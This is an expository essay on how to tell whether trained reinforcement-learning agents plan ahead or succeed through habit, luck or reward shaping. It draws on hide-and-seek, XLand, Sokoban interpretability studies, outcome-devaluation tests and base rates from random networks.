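The comparison supports the claim that competition leads to more recognisable tool use than curiosity does, but it is much weaker as a base rate. The researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved, but did not report how often curious agents, or agents acting at random, enclosed themselves or climbed ramps. An agent that pushes boxes around for long enough might occasionally produce a crude fort, and the movement figures would not reveal it.

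The team didn't match the search budgets either. They trained the curious agents until their movement statistics levelled off, which is reasonable for comparing movement, but a rare behaviour might appear much later. If the team had stopped training the hide-and-seek agents at ramp locking, which they took for the final stage, they would have concluded that competition doesn't lead to surfing.

### Competition as a series of clicks

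A bigger problem is that the curious agents lacked the hide-and-seek reward. With that reward, a hider that happens to stand behind a box scores for the few steps it stays out of sight. A second box hides it from more directions, and locking the boxes stops the seekers from pulling them away. Each partial fort earns some reward, so hiders get feedback before they finish one. For a curious agent, a finished fort is just another new arrangement, and the agent has little reason to rebuild it once it is familiar.

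The logic function EQU in Avida also depended on rewards for simpler steps, and nobody would conclude that the populations that evolved it had foresight. A failed curiosity baseline in hide-and-seek rules out the explanation that any active agent would stumble into the behaviour. It doesn't show whether the behaviour comes from foresight or from habits that the reward built up, because the curious agents had neither the reward nor the opponents that would have built those habits.

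The study's own variations suggest that the later strategies depend on the training conditions, because agents trained by competition also missed them when the researchers changed the arena. All three versions with interior walls went through all six stages. Of the four without them, one reached four stages and the other three reached only two, so their seekers never learned to use ramps. In two of those three, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. Walls probably help because they form part of the fort, so hiders need fewer boxes to finish it.

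Changing the critic also affected what the agents learned. In the standard set-up, the critic receives information about the whole arena during training, including objects hidden from the agents. When the team restricted it to what each agent could see, training with the same computing power never progressed beyond ramp use. The agents had the same view during play in both cases, but with the restricted critic, training estimated less accurately which actions had been good.

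A version of the game with food roughly shows how this depends on the size of the step. Hiders could eat a piece of food when nobody saw them, and a new piece then appeared elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating safely, they needed a fort around the whole square. When the square's side was a sixth of the arena's, they learned to build one after about 15 billion samples. At a fifth they needed 45 billion, and at a quarter they built a small fort and ignored the food. One would expect this if agents must first complete a large fort by accident, since larger forts are harder to complete. The largest fort may also have taken too long to build within an episode, in which case a planner would have ignored the food too.

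A fairer baseline would keep the reward and the opponents but change the search, for example by evolving seekers through mutation and selection against the same hiders. If, on a comparable budget, these seekers never learned to surf, that would show that the stepping stones were not enough for every kind of search. Even then, as with the Breakout tunnel, reinforcement learning might only have made better use of the score.

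### Shelter builders that could not build a shelter

Baker and colleagues also tested whether skills from hide-and-seek carried over to five new tasks. They compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek with agents pretrained on count-based exploration and agents that started from random weights. Each pretrained network kept most of its weights but got a new final layer.

| Task | What the agent had to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
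|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object Counting | Say how many boxes had gone left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
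| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as random weights, but learned more slowly |

The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had built forts over hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues also tested policies from different stages of training. On Lock and Return, a policy from the sixth stage did 20% better than one from the first. On the box-arranging tasks, a policy from the first stage, which came before any tool use, did about as well as the later ones.

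If the hiders had built forts because they represented how a wall of boxes blocks a line of sight, that knowledge would probably have helped with the cylinder. It seems more likely that they had learned a routine that worked in one game. The researchers give a similar explanation. They describe the skills as "entangled and difficult to fine-tune", and attribute the gains on three tasks to reusing what the network had learned about perceiving the world.

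However, this is only moderate evidence against foresight. The agent wasn't told that its new task was to build a shelter. It had to learn this from a penalty for each of 100 imaginary rays that reached the cylinder, after part of its network had been wiped. Even a person who understood shelters might take a while to work out what the penalty was for.

The tests also don't support the filter. The curious agents beat the hide-and-seek agents at Object Counting, although they had shown none of the six strategies. For the four tasks without ramps, the team had trained the curious agents without ramps too, so those agents could not have learned to use them.

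### Tool use on unseen tasks

Success on a task the agent never trained on is harder to attribute to stepping stones, since no reward in that task has shaped the policy. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, looked for such success in XLand, a DeepMind environment that generates 3D worlds and games. The agent gets a description of its goal, such as being near a purple pyramid, but does not observe its reward. It can carry objects, and in some tasks it has a gadget to freeze an object in place for five seconds. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

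The training included a random baseline. Before using a task, the system ran the agent and a policy that chose actions at random for ten episodes each. It accepted the task only if the agent did clearly better and the random policy scored poorly. Passing this filter evidently takes some learning, but it can't take much foresight, because half-trained agents passed it early in training.

The researchers describe one case as tool use. The purple pyramid was on an upper floor and there was no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent circled the block and threw objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, and the agent froze it there. When the pyramid came into view behind the slab, which now looked like a ramp, the agent's internal estimate of future reward rose sharply and the agent walked up.

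Stooke and colleagues suggest that the throwing may have been a search for a hidden ramp, or that the agent may have learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it doesn't know what to do. The timing favours the second reading, because the estimate rose only once the ramp was in place. Freezing the slab is more suggestive of purpose, since it happened before the rise. But agents trained on millions of tasks may well have a habit of freezing objects in useful-looking positions.

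In a case the researchers call experimentation, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and reshuffled them for dozens of seconds until it "stumbles upon" a correct arrangement, and then it stopped. The agent could evidently recognise success without seeing its reward, which a random policy cannot do, but this does not show that it could foresee how to succeed.

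DeepMind's 2021 blog post *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* says it is "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" because the behaviours often look accidental, yet occur consistently. Accidental behaviour can still occur consistently if an agent makes enough attempts. If each throw of a slab at a ledge has, say, a 5% chance of making a usable ramp, and an agent makes 20 throws in a two-minute episode, it gets a ramp in 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of episodes. One could distinguish accident from purpose by checking whether the agent throws slabs at the ledge more often when a ramp would help than when it wouldn't.

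A third case is the best sign of something closer to foresight. An agent with several acceptable goals was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its network estimates a separate value for each goal. The value of putting the pyramid near the sphere rose sharply, and the agent went there instead. Each value is tied to a particular outcome, unlike the single value of a state in Mountain Car. But training still set these values from past rewards, and although the value and the behaviour changed together, the case doesn't show that one caused the other.

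The failures are at least as informative. In one task, the agents had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach their target, but they fell in and could not get out. Trial and error doesn't help when the first mistake is final, so this task comes closer than the others to requiring foresight. Stooke and colleagues point out that training never included inescapable places and suggest that the agents assumed they could not get trapped. A planner that made the same false assumption would also have fallen in. The agents also failed when they needed several ramps to climb several floors.

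### Solving new tasks within a few tries

DeepMind's next agent in this environment, AdA, is a better argument for the filter. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how AdA gets several trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, at an unfamiliar task with hidden rules. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might make both disappear and a new object appear. AdA's memory carries over between trials, while its weights stay fixed. The researchers report "hypothesis-driven exploration" and say that AdA adapts about as fast as trained human players.

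Luck is a poor explanation here. If random behaviour solved a task in 2% of trials, it would succeed at least once in five trials only about 10% of the time. Selection cannot explain the improvement within those trials either, because no weights change.

However, AdA's earlier training can explain this behaviour. AdA had practised on a huge range of tasks with the same structure, up to six trials at a time, and the reward favoured ways of exploring that improved results in later trials. A simple rule for such tasks is to try a new pair of objects each time and, once a pair works, keep using it. Five objects make ten possible pairs. If one pair is right and each trial allows one attempt, an agent following the rule finds it within ten trials and then succeeds every time, while an agent choosing at random continues to succeed in one trial in ten on average. The rule requires only a memory of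 what has already happened, though an observer might well describe it as testing hypotheses.

AdA contains a model that predicts rewards and values four steps ahead, or about half a second. The researchers use those predictions to train the policy, and they do not describe AdA as searching through possible futures when it acts. Whether its fast adaptation involves foresight therefore remains an open question. Success on the *first* trial, in an unfamiliar task where a mistake cannot be undone, would be harder to explain as the result of a learned way of exploring.

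Pretrained agents make the hide-and-seek comparison even harder. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to the game with one hider and one seeker, who take turns, see through a neural renderer, and reflect on what happened to revise written "playbooks". The agents reach tool-use milestones like those of 2019 without exploring from scratch. Random actions would surely miss most of these milestones on the same small budget. But the agents' pretraining may have included descriptions of ramps, barricades and perhaps the OpenAI study itself, in which case they would have known the solutions in advance. Nobody seems to have rerun the 2019 comparison with curiosity-driven agents and counted how many forts they build.

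## The view that how a behaviour was found does not show how the finished agent chooses it

Suppose someone reran the hide-and-seek comparison and counted the forts that curious agents build. Whether the count was zero or one fort in every ten episodes, it would not show how a trained hider decides where to push its next box. The count is about *discovery*, the process that first produced the behaviour, rather than *execution*, what happens inside the finished agent when it acts.

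A process that doesn't plan can produce an agent that does, as natural evolution produced human beings. Behaviour that was first planned can also become habit. Someone who has just moved house may drive to the old address after work, on a route they once worked out carefully from a map. On this view, a base rate is evidence only about how a behaviour was discovered, and finding out whether the agent uses foresight requires examining the finished agent.

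Experiments with rats show the same separation. In the studies that *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews, a rat learns an action that produces food, such as pressing a lever. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and tests whether it still presses. The test withholds food because receiving it would let the rat learn the new value of pressing. Rats press less after moderate training, as one would expect if they press to get the food, but they keep pressing after extensive training. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes a harsher version that pairs the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride, and extensively trained animals often carried on even then.

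Both groups of rats learned to press through reward, so their training alone can't show which rats press for the food. Neither can their behaviour before the food lost its value. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) makes the same point about people, whose actions may come from goals, habits or both at once.

How a behaviour was found and how the finished agent chooses it are not entirely separate questions. A network with random weights that solves Mountain Car is itself a finished policy, and almost certainly one without foresight. A high success rate among random policies therefore shows that the behaviour can be carried out without foresight, but not whether the trained agent carries it out that way.

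### Sokoban agents without a world model

The most detailed evidence that training without planning can produce an agent that plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on levels with four boxes using *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which reward adjusts the policy and the network is not trained to predict the next state of the board. Their network, the DRC, keeps a separate memory for each square of the board and updates it using the memories of neighbouring squares. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set.

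Guez et al. defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to generalise to new layouts, learn from fairly little data, and make good use of extra thinking time. They tested the last of these by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network could keep computing on an unchanged board. This improved the DRC's results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not improve those of a simpler recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory. The DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version.

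These results make it very unlikely that the agent follows a memorised list of moves. But extra time might also help an agent that doesn't look ahead, for example by letting it recognise the layout more accurately.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. This is close to the definition of foresight used here.

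They first guessed that a plan might consist of answers to two questions about each square. From which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will the agent next push a box off it? Each answer is up, down, left, right or never, and letting the agent finish the level reveals which is correct.

Then they trained *linear probes*, very simple programs that try to read these answers from the network's memory. In each layer, the memory of a square consists of 32 numbers, g. The probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k, for each possible answer k. It calculates

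l_k = w_k · g

and picks the answer with the highest l_k. Five answers need only 160 weights, too few for the probe to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network must have worked out information about its future moves. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the moves they decoded came steadily closer to the ones it later made.

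A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so the team edited the memory to see whether behaviour would follow. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. On squares of the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never". Where the long route began, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it:

g′ = g + w_k

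An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the same edits were made with weights from untrained, random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
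| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained probes were clearly better overall. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples, such as the agent dropping a blocked route for a longer one.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried similar edits on hard standard levels instead of handmade ones. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the memory changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent tended to resist edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. A probe for the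 agent's own direction was also fairly accurate, but edits based on it worked in only 7.1% of cases, so being able to read something from a network doesn't show that the network relies on it.

Early in a level, this agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its score by 0.1 points. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making the agent think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to walk in circles to give its plan time to develop. But the circling may itself be a stored habit, since training would reinforce it if levels went better afterwards.

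### How the network builds its plan

In 2024, Taufeeque's team found no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared their values. They concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. In 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the same network more closely in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them.

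The network's memory has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. The team identified 59 of them as *path channels*. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network uses these channels to build a plan:

1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths a little further in each round of computing, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights that do this shift each mark to the square where the move would lead, so they contain part of a model of the game.
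3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two routes conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

When the researchers removed the connections responsible for the last step, both routes stayed active in a level with two equally good routes. They also stopped the path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The path group is larger, but doing this to only 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

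This is foresight by the definition used here, because the network represents where a box will go and pushes it accordingly. The foresight is narrow, however, because the path channels do not represent the penalty for each step. The network usually takes short routes, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes.

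So a training method that involves no planning produced an agent that plans. This doesn't show that mutation and selection could build the same agent with a realistic amount of training, since reinforcement learning gets much more information from each episode. Sokoban is also a favourable case because its rules involve only neighbouring squares and the DRC's memory has the same shape as the board, which probably makes a plan easier to learn and to find. The 2025 results hold for four other networks of the same design. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

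### Five tests for a wall-climbing agent

Researchers can also test for foresight without examining the network's internals. Suppose an agent in a simulated room earns points for reaching a battery on a high ledge. The agent pushes a crate against the wall and wedges itself into the gap. The simulator corrects the overlap by pushing the agent upwards, much as a bug in NERO let robots wiggle up walls. The agent may have a stored habit of wedging itself in beside crates, or it may foresee that doing so will take it up to the battery.

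Five changes to the situation could help separate these explanations. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout, except that the agent may learn the battery's new value in the second test.

| Change | Prediction for a stored trick | Prediction for foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the collision error | It keeps wedging itself in, however often it fails | It gives up after a few failures and tries something else |
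| Make the battery harmful | It still climbs | It stays on the floor |
| Move the crate across the room | It pushes at the bare wall | It fetches the crate |
| Present a new problem once | It succeeds no more often than by chance | It often succeeds at the first attempt |
| Allow extra computing steps | Its choices stay the same | Its choices improve, especially where a mistake is final |

Fixing the simulator's error and checking whether the agent still wedges itself in is the weakest test. Even an agent that plans ahead perfectly would do so on the first attempt, because it cannot know that the simulator has changed. If its world model is stored in fixed weights and it has no memory of earlier attempts, it will keep expecting the lift. Persistence is therefore evidence of a stored trick only if the agent can remember its failures.

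Moving the crate is more informative if the crate always stood in the same place during training. It also helps to run the test with no battery on the ledge, because an agent that still fetches the crate probably just has a habit of moving crates to walls.

A new problem could put the ledge on the far side of a pit and replace the crate with a loose door panel. The agent gets one attempt, so it cannot succeed by using feedback from earlier attempts at that problem. It could still succeed by luck, so it would be better to set many different problems and allow one attempt at each.

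Extra computing steps should be tested in a situation where thinking could help, such as one with two crates, one of which will jam in a corner for good if the agent pushes the other first. The test works only on an agent that can keep computing while its view stays the same, because a network without memory would give the same answer every time, even if it did some planning within a single pass. An agent that already takes the time it needs may not improve either. In Sokoban, the benefit of extra steps on medium levels slowly shrank late in training, which Taufeeque's team tentatively put down to the network learning when to think.

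### Changing what the outcome is worth

The battery test has the same design as the lever experiment. The experimenter places the agent directly on the ledge, lets it learn that the battery now takes points away, and returns it to the floor. The agent has then learned something new about the outcome without practising the climb towards it.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this idea into a standard test for learning programs. The environment has two end points, which at first are worth 4 and 2 points. After training, the more valuable one drops to 1 point, and the program gets to practise only in a small area around it, from which it can't leave. The researchers then start it midway between the two. A program that looks ahead should go straight to the end point worth 2. In a small grid world, a program that learned a model and recalculated all its values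 did so immediately, whereas model-free programs needed more training.

But some planners fail this test. The team adapted Mountain Car by adding a second end point, reached when the car comes almost to rest at the bottom of the valley. They tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches ahead using a learned model. Their measure adds up the shortfall during retraining, so an ideal planner scores zero. MuZero scored 2,240 at its best setting, and Sarsa(λ), a model-free program, scored 7,300.

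*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small difference in how a program learns can stop it from adapting. The paper compares two simple programs that both learn a model and use it to look one step ahead. After each move, one program updates the estimated value of a randomly chosen state, while the other updates only the state it is in. Only the first adapted when the end point changed. The second practised only near the changed end point, so it never updated its values for the rest of the grid.

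PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep-learning programs that learn world models, also adapted poorly. According to *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), part of the trouble is that such programs keep training on outdated experience. Deleting old samples from around the places the program had just revisited let both programs adapt. So if the wall-climber still goes for the harmful battery, it may be acting from habit or planning with outdated information.

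Tests of this kind can also produce false positives. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a task that psychologists use to detect planning. The subject chooses between two actions, each of which usually leads to a different place, and either place may contain a reward. Under some conditions, model-free strategies looked like planning. One such strategy is a rule like "if the last reward was in the left-hand place, take action A", which works without any representation of where A leads.

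*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a version of the task that occasionally reverses where each action usually leads. A subject following the fixed rule then goes to the wrong place, but one that tracks where the actions lead can adjust. One could test the wall-climber similarly by giving it two crates that lift it to different ledges and sometimes swapping them.

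### What broad training can imitate

A sceptic can reply that an agent with enough varied training might pass several of these tests without looking ahead. Suppose it has practised in 100,000 rooms, with crates in every position, batteries of different values and some walls that nobody can climb. It could learn to fetch a crate whenever there is a good battery on a ledge, and to give up if it hasn't risen after two seconds. An agent following this rule would pass the moved-crate and repaired-simulator tests. It could also handle harmful batteries if they have a different colour that it has seen before.

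The reply is right about those cases, but "it generalised from training" describes a success without explaining it. The Sokoban agents generalised from 900,000 training levels, and researchers who examined the internals of one found that it did so by building plans. Guez and colleagues ask whether a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. Under a definition based on represented consequences, the answer depends on how the imitation works.

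The value test is still informative if the battery looks the same as before and training never changed the value of an outcome separately from the route to it. One-attempt problems are also informative if they need a combination of steps that no training room required. These conditions are easy to check for a small simulator, but very hard to check for an agent whose training data nobody can search thoroughly. If an agent's answers change when it has extra computing time, that can be evidence against a fixed rule that gives the same answer however long it runs. But this doesn't show what the agent is computing, so it is most useful alongside probes and edits like those in the Sokoban studies.

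For the wall-climber, researchers could look for a representation of the battery's location while the agent is still on the floor, then edit it to indicate a different location. If the agent stops fetching the crate, that would be good evidence that it fetches the crate because of where the battery is. To show that the agent also foresees the lift, they would need to find and edit a representation of the agent on the ledge. Failing to find one would prove little, since Taufeeque's team initially missed the competing routes in a network of only 1.29 million parameters.

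## How often random actions and random networks succeed

Counting how often untrained networks succeed takes much less effort than probing and editing a trained network, which is slow, specialised work. Oller and colleagues ran their 10,000 random networks per architecture on five standard control tasks in less than 20 hours on one computer. Because these networks were untrained, neither foresight nor learning from reward can explain what they did well.

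The easiest task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole. It earns a point per step, up to 200, and an average of 195 counts as solving the task. The simplest networks were *linear*, meaning they had no hidden layer, and needed only eight weights for CartPole. More than 3% of them solved it. At a 3% success rate, it takes about 33 networks on average to find a solution, and a batch of 100 contains at least one about 95% of the time. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated learning algorithms.

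Random networks did less well on most of the other tasks.

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best linear network | Best network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Mountain Car | −110 | −120.2 | −123.3 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 90 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −60 | −75.6 | −76.0 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | −140 | −811.6 | −635.3 |

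In the ordinary version of Mountain Car, a score of −200 means that the car never reached the goal. The best linear network averaged −120.2, and the 99.9th percentile was −144.2, so about ten of the 10,000 networks needed 144 steps or fewer on average. None reached −110, the score needed to solve the task. The true rate of solving it is probably below 0.03%, because at that rate a sample of 10,000 would contain no solution only 5% of the time.

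But the −110 comes from public leaderboards and measures speed. Every car has to back away from the flag before it can reach it, and at least one linear network in a thousand manages this fairly reliably. That higher rate is the relevant baseline if the detour is what seems impressive, rather than how fast the car completes it.

### How the choice of network changes the rate

Oller and colleagues repeated the experiment with *bias units*, which add a constant to each output. Bias units are a routine feature of neural networks, but they made random networks much worse at Mountain Car. The best linear network now averaged −158.1, and the 99.9th percentile fell to −200, which means at least 999 in every 1,000 of these networks never reached the flag in any of their 20 episodes. The percentile also fell to −200 for both kinds of larger network.

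A lack of ability can't explain this, because a network whose bias weights are all zero behaves exactly like one without bias units. A more likely reason is the scale of the inputs. A linear network without bias units prefers "right" to "left" when

a·x + c·v > 0

where x is the car's position, v is its velocity, and a and c are the differences between the "right" and "left" weights for each input. To push with the motion, the network needs a positive c and a velocity term that outweighs the position term. Near the valley floor x is about −0.5, but v only reaches about 0.01 on the first swing. So a has to be less than about a fiftieth of c in size. When both come from the same normal distribution, the probability of this is arctan(1/50)/π, or about 0.6%. Some of those networks will still fail because "off" has the highest output.

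A bias unit adds a third term, b, to the left-hand side. It is typically as large as a, and nothing scales it down. For velocity to determine the push everywhere on the slope, both a and b must now happen to be tiny, rather than a alone.

The units of measurement matter just as much. If the environment reported velocity in units a hundred times smaller, so that 0.01 became 1, the absolute value of a would only have to be less than twice that of c. About 35% of random draws would meet that condition, even though the car, the hill and the possible ways of driving would be the same.

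A base rate therefore depends on the kind of network, its inputs and the distribution its weights are drawn from, as well as on the task. Some of these choices may not matter. Oller and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they drew the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. But architecture mattered a lot in the continuous version of Mountain Car, in which the agent chooses how hard to push and is penalised for the force it uses. The best linear network scored zero, which means that it hardly pushed and never reached the goal. The best network with two hidden layers scored 96.1, enough to solve the task. The linear networks probably failed because a velocity of 0.01 multiplied by a weight of about 1 produces only about a hundredth of the full push.

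The obvious comparison gives the random networks the same architecture and inputs as the trained agent. This is easy for networks with 6 or 40 weights, but Oller and colleagues acknowledge that random guessing seems impractical for the large networks that play Atari games from screen images.

Even when no random network succeeds, the spread of their scores contains information. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, measure how much knowing the network's weights tells one about its score:

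I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, R is the score of an episode and Θ stands for the weights. Suppose that in one task half of the random networks always win and half always lose. The overall uncertainty is 1 bit, but no uncertainty remains once the network is known, so the measure is 1. In another task, every network wins half of its episodes by luck, so the measure is 0. The success rate per episode is 50% in both, but only in the first task can a search find networks that are better than others. Furuta and colleagues found that a variant of this measure, based on how close episodes come to the best possible score, predicted the performance of real learning algorithms on a range of benchmarks better than the alternatives they tried.

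### What averaging random play can reveal

Random actions can be useful even if they rarely complete a task, because their average results may show which first move is better. Suppose a game lasts three moves, each either left or right. Going left first earns 1 point in total. Going right first earns nothing, but each later move to the right earns 2 points. If left and right are equally likely on the later moves, going right first averages 2 points, so it is the better first move even under random play.

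In a three-move game, playing the last two moves at random gives an average of 1 point after starting left and 2 points after starting right. An agent that chooses each move by comparing such averages goes right every time and gets the maximum of 4 points. An observer would see it give up a guaranteed point for a larger reward later, but the agent needs only the average scores of games played at random to make that choice.

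A random policy's *Q-value* is the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting at random afterwards. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan calculated these values exactly for 155 environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the video-game benchmark Procgen and 33 small grid worlds. Some environments have tens of millions of states, and the researchers shortened some of the games to keep the number manageable.

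For each environment, they checked whether always taking the action with the highest value under random play is optimal. They also trained PPO, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded whether it found an optimal policy within 5 million steps.

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

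Always choosing the action with the highest average return under random play is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds, and in 84% of the 95 that PPO solved. Where this holds, an agent could learn to play perfectly without representing any future consequence.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a learning algorithm called GORP ("greedy over random policy"). It works out one move at a time:

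1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. Play each sequence m times in the environment, finish each episode with random actions, and average the total reward.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
4. Go on to the next move, replaying the moves already chosen to get there.

The number k is the depth of lookahead, though the algorithm has no model of the game and just tries the sequences out. Keeping whatever scored best in earlier trials doesn't count as foresight under the definition used here.

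A change to the three-move game shows why k matters. Suppose that after starting right, the agent earns 3 points only if both later moves are also to the right. Random play does this a quarter of the time, so starting right averages 0.75 points. Starting left still earns 1 point, so with k = 1 the algorithm wrongly goes left. With k = 2 it tries the sequence right-right, which averages 1.5 points because only the last move is random, so it correctly goes right.

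Increasing the number of rollouts, m, reduces the effect of bad luck. In the original game, a single random rollout after starting right scores more than 1 point only 75% of the time, while the average of ten rollouts is above 1 point about 98% of the time. The closer two moves are in value, the more rollouts it takes to tell them apart.

With A possible actions and T moves per episode, the whole procedure takes T²·A^k·m steps in the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues combine k and m into a single number, the *effective horizon*:

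H = k + log_A m

H is the smallest value that any choice of k gives, and m is the smallest number of rollouts that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The number of steps needed is then T²·A^H. Without any helpful structure, an algorithm may have to try almost all A^T action sequences, so H replaces the length of the game, T, in the exponent. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula for a 50-step game gives about 10^25 steps, while PPO and DQN (the program that dug the tunnel in Breakout) both solved it in fewer than 1.5 million.

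Across the environments each algorithm solved, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. The two algorithms' learning times correlate with each other at 0.77, so the bound predicts either one about as well as the other algorithm does. GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the environments. It also beat both PPO and DQN on two of seven full-length Atari games.

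However, the table shows only what averages of random play can reveal in principle, and doesn't show how many games are needed to estimate them. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the correct first action has a tiny positive value under random play and the others have zero, so acting greedily is optimal. But a random playout from the correct first action finds the reward with probability only 1/A^(T−1), so the effective horizon is about as long as the game. This may be why PPO failed in some of the 24 environments where acting greedily would have worked.

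These environments are also *deterministic*, so the same actions always lead to the same result and GORP only has to learn a list of moves. In *stochastic* environments, which involve chance, a fixed list soon fails, and a learner has to use what worked in some states to act well in similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues leave this as an open question in the 2023 paper, though they mention promising early results for such environments.

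### Physical puzzles with one move

Physical puzzles seem better suited to detecting planning, because the player acts once per attempt and can't correct anything afterwards. *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of such puzzles in a two-dimensional world of balls, bars and jars. The player adds one ball of any size wherever it fits, or two balls in a harder version, and the objects then move under gravity. The goal might be for a green ball to touch a blue wall for at least three seconds. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player can try again. Each version has 25 types of puzzle with 100 variants each.

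An agent that placed balls at random solved 6.8% and 7.7% of the one-ball puzzles within ten attempts in two test settings. With two balls, it solved 2.2% and 3.2%.

A larger budget reverses the result. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a set of fewer than 100,000 random placements contained a solution to every one-ball puzzle and to 95% of the two-ball puzzles they checked. This is partly because they used random placements to confirm that each puzzle was solvable, so a puzzle that random search practically never solves could not have got into the collection.

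Some of the puzzles also take only a few random attempts to solve while others take thousands, which makes an average success rate misleading. Suppose that random placement solves half the puzzles once in ten attempts and the other half once in 10,000. With 100 attempts at each puzzle, it would solve about half of them, including almost all the easy ones and very few of the hard ones. The average rate is about 5% per attempt, and applying it to every puzzle would put the share solved at more than 99%. The formula for repeated tries therefore has to be applied to each puzzle separately.

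Bakhtin and colleagues compared the random agent with a version of DQN that learned from 100,000 random placements per training puzzle. From the starting scene, the DQN agent estimated whether each of 10,000 candidate placements would work, then tried the most promising ones. On new variants of familiar puzzle types, it solved 81.4% of one-ball puzzles within ten attempts, compared with 7.7% for random placement.

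This agent doesn't represent the path of the ball or anything else that happens between the placement and the result. It is a borderline case, because it earns reward only for reaching the goal, so its estimate is in effect a prediction that the goal will be reached. But it bases that prediction on which placements worked in similar scenes. On unfamiliar types of puzzle, its success rate fell to 34.5%, which suggests that it depended heavily on this similarity, though it still did about five times as well as random placement. An agent can evidently do much better than random placement without simulating what will happen.

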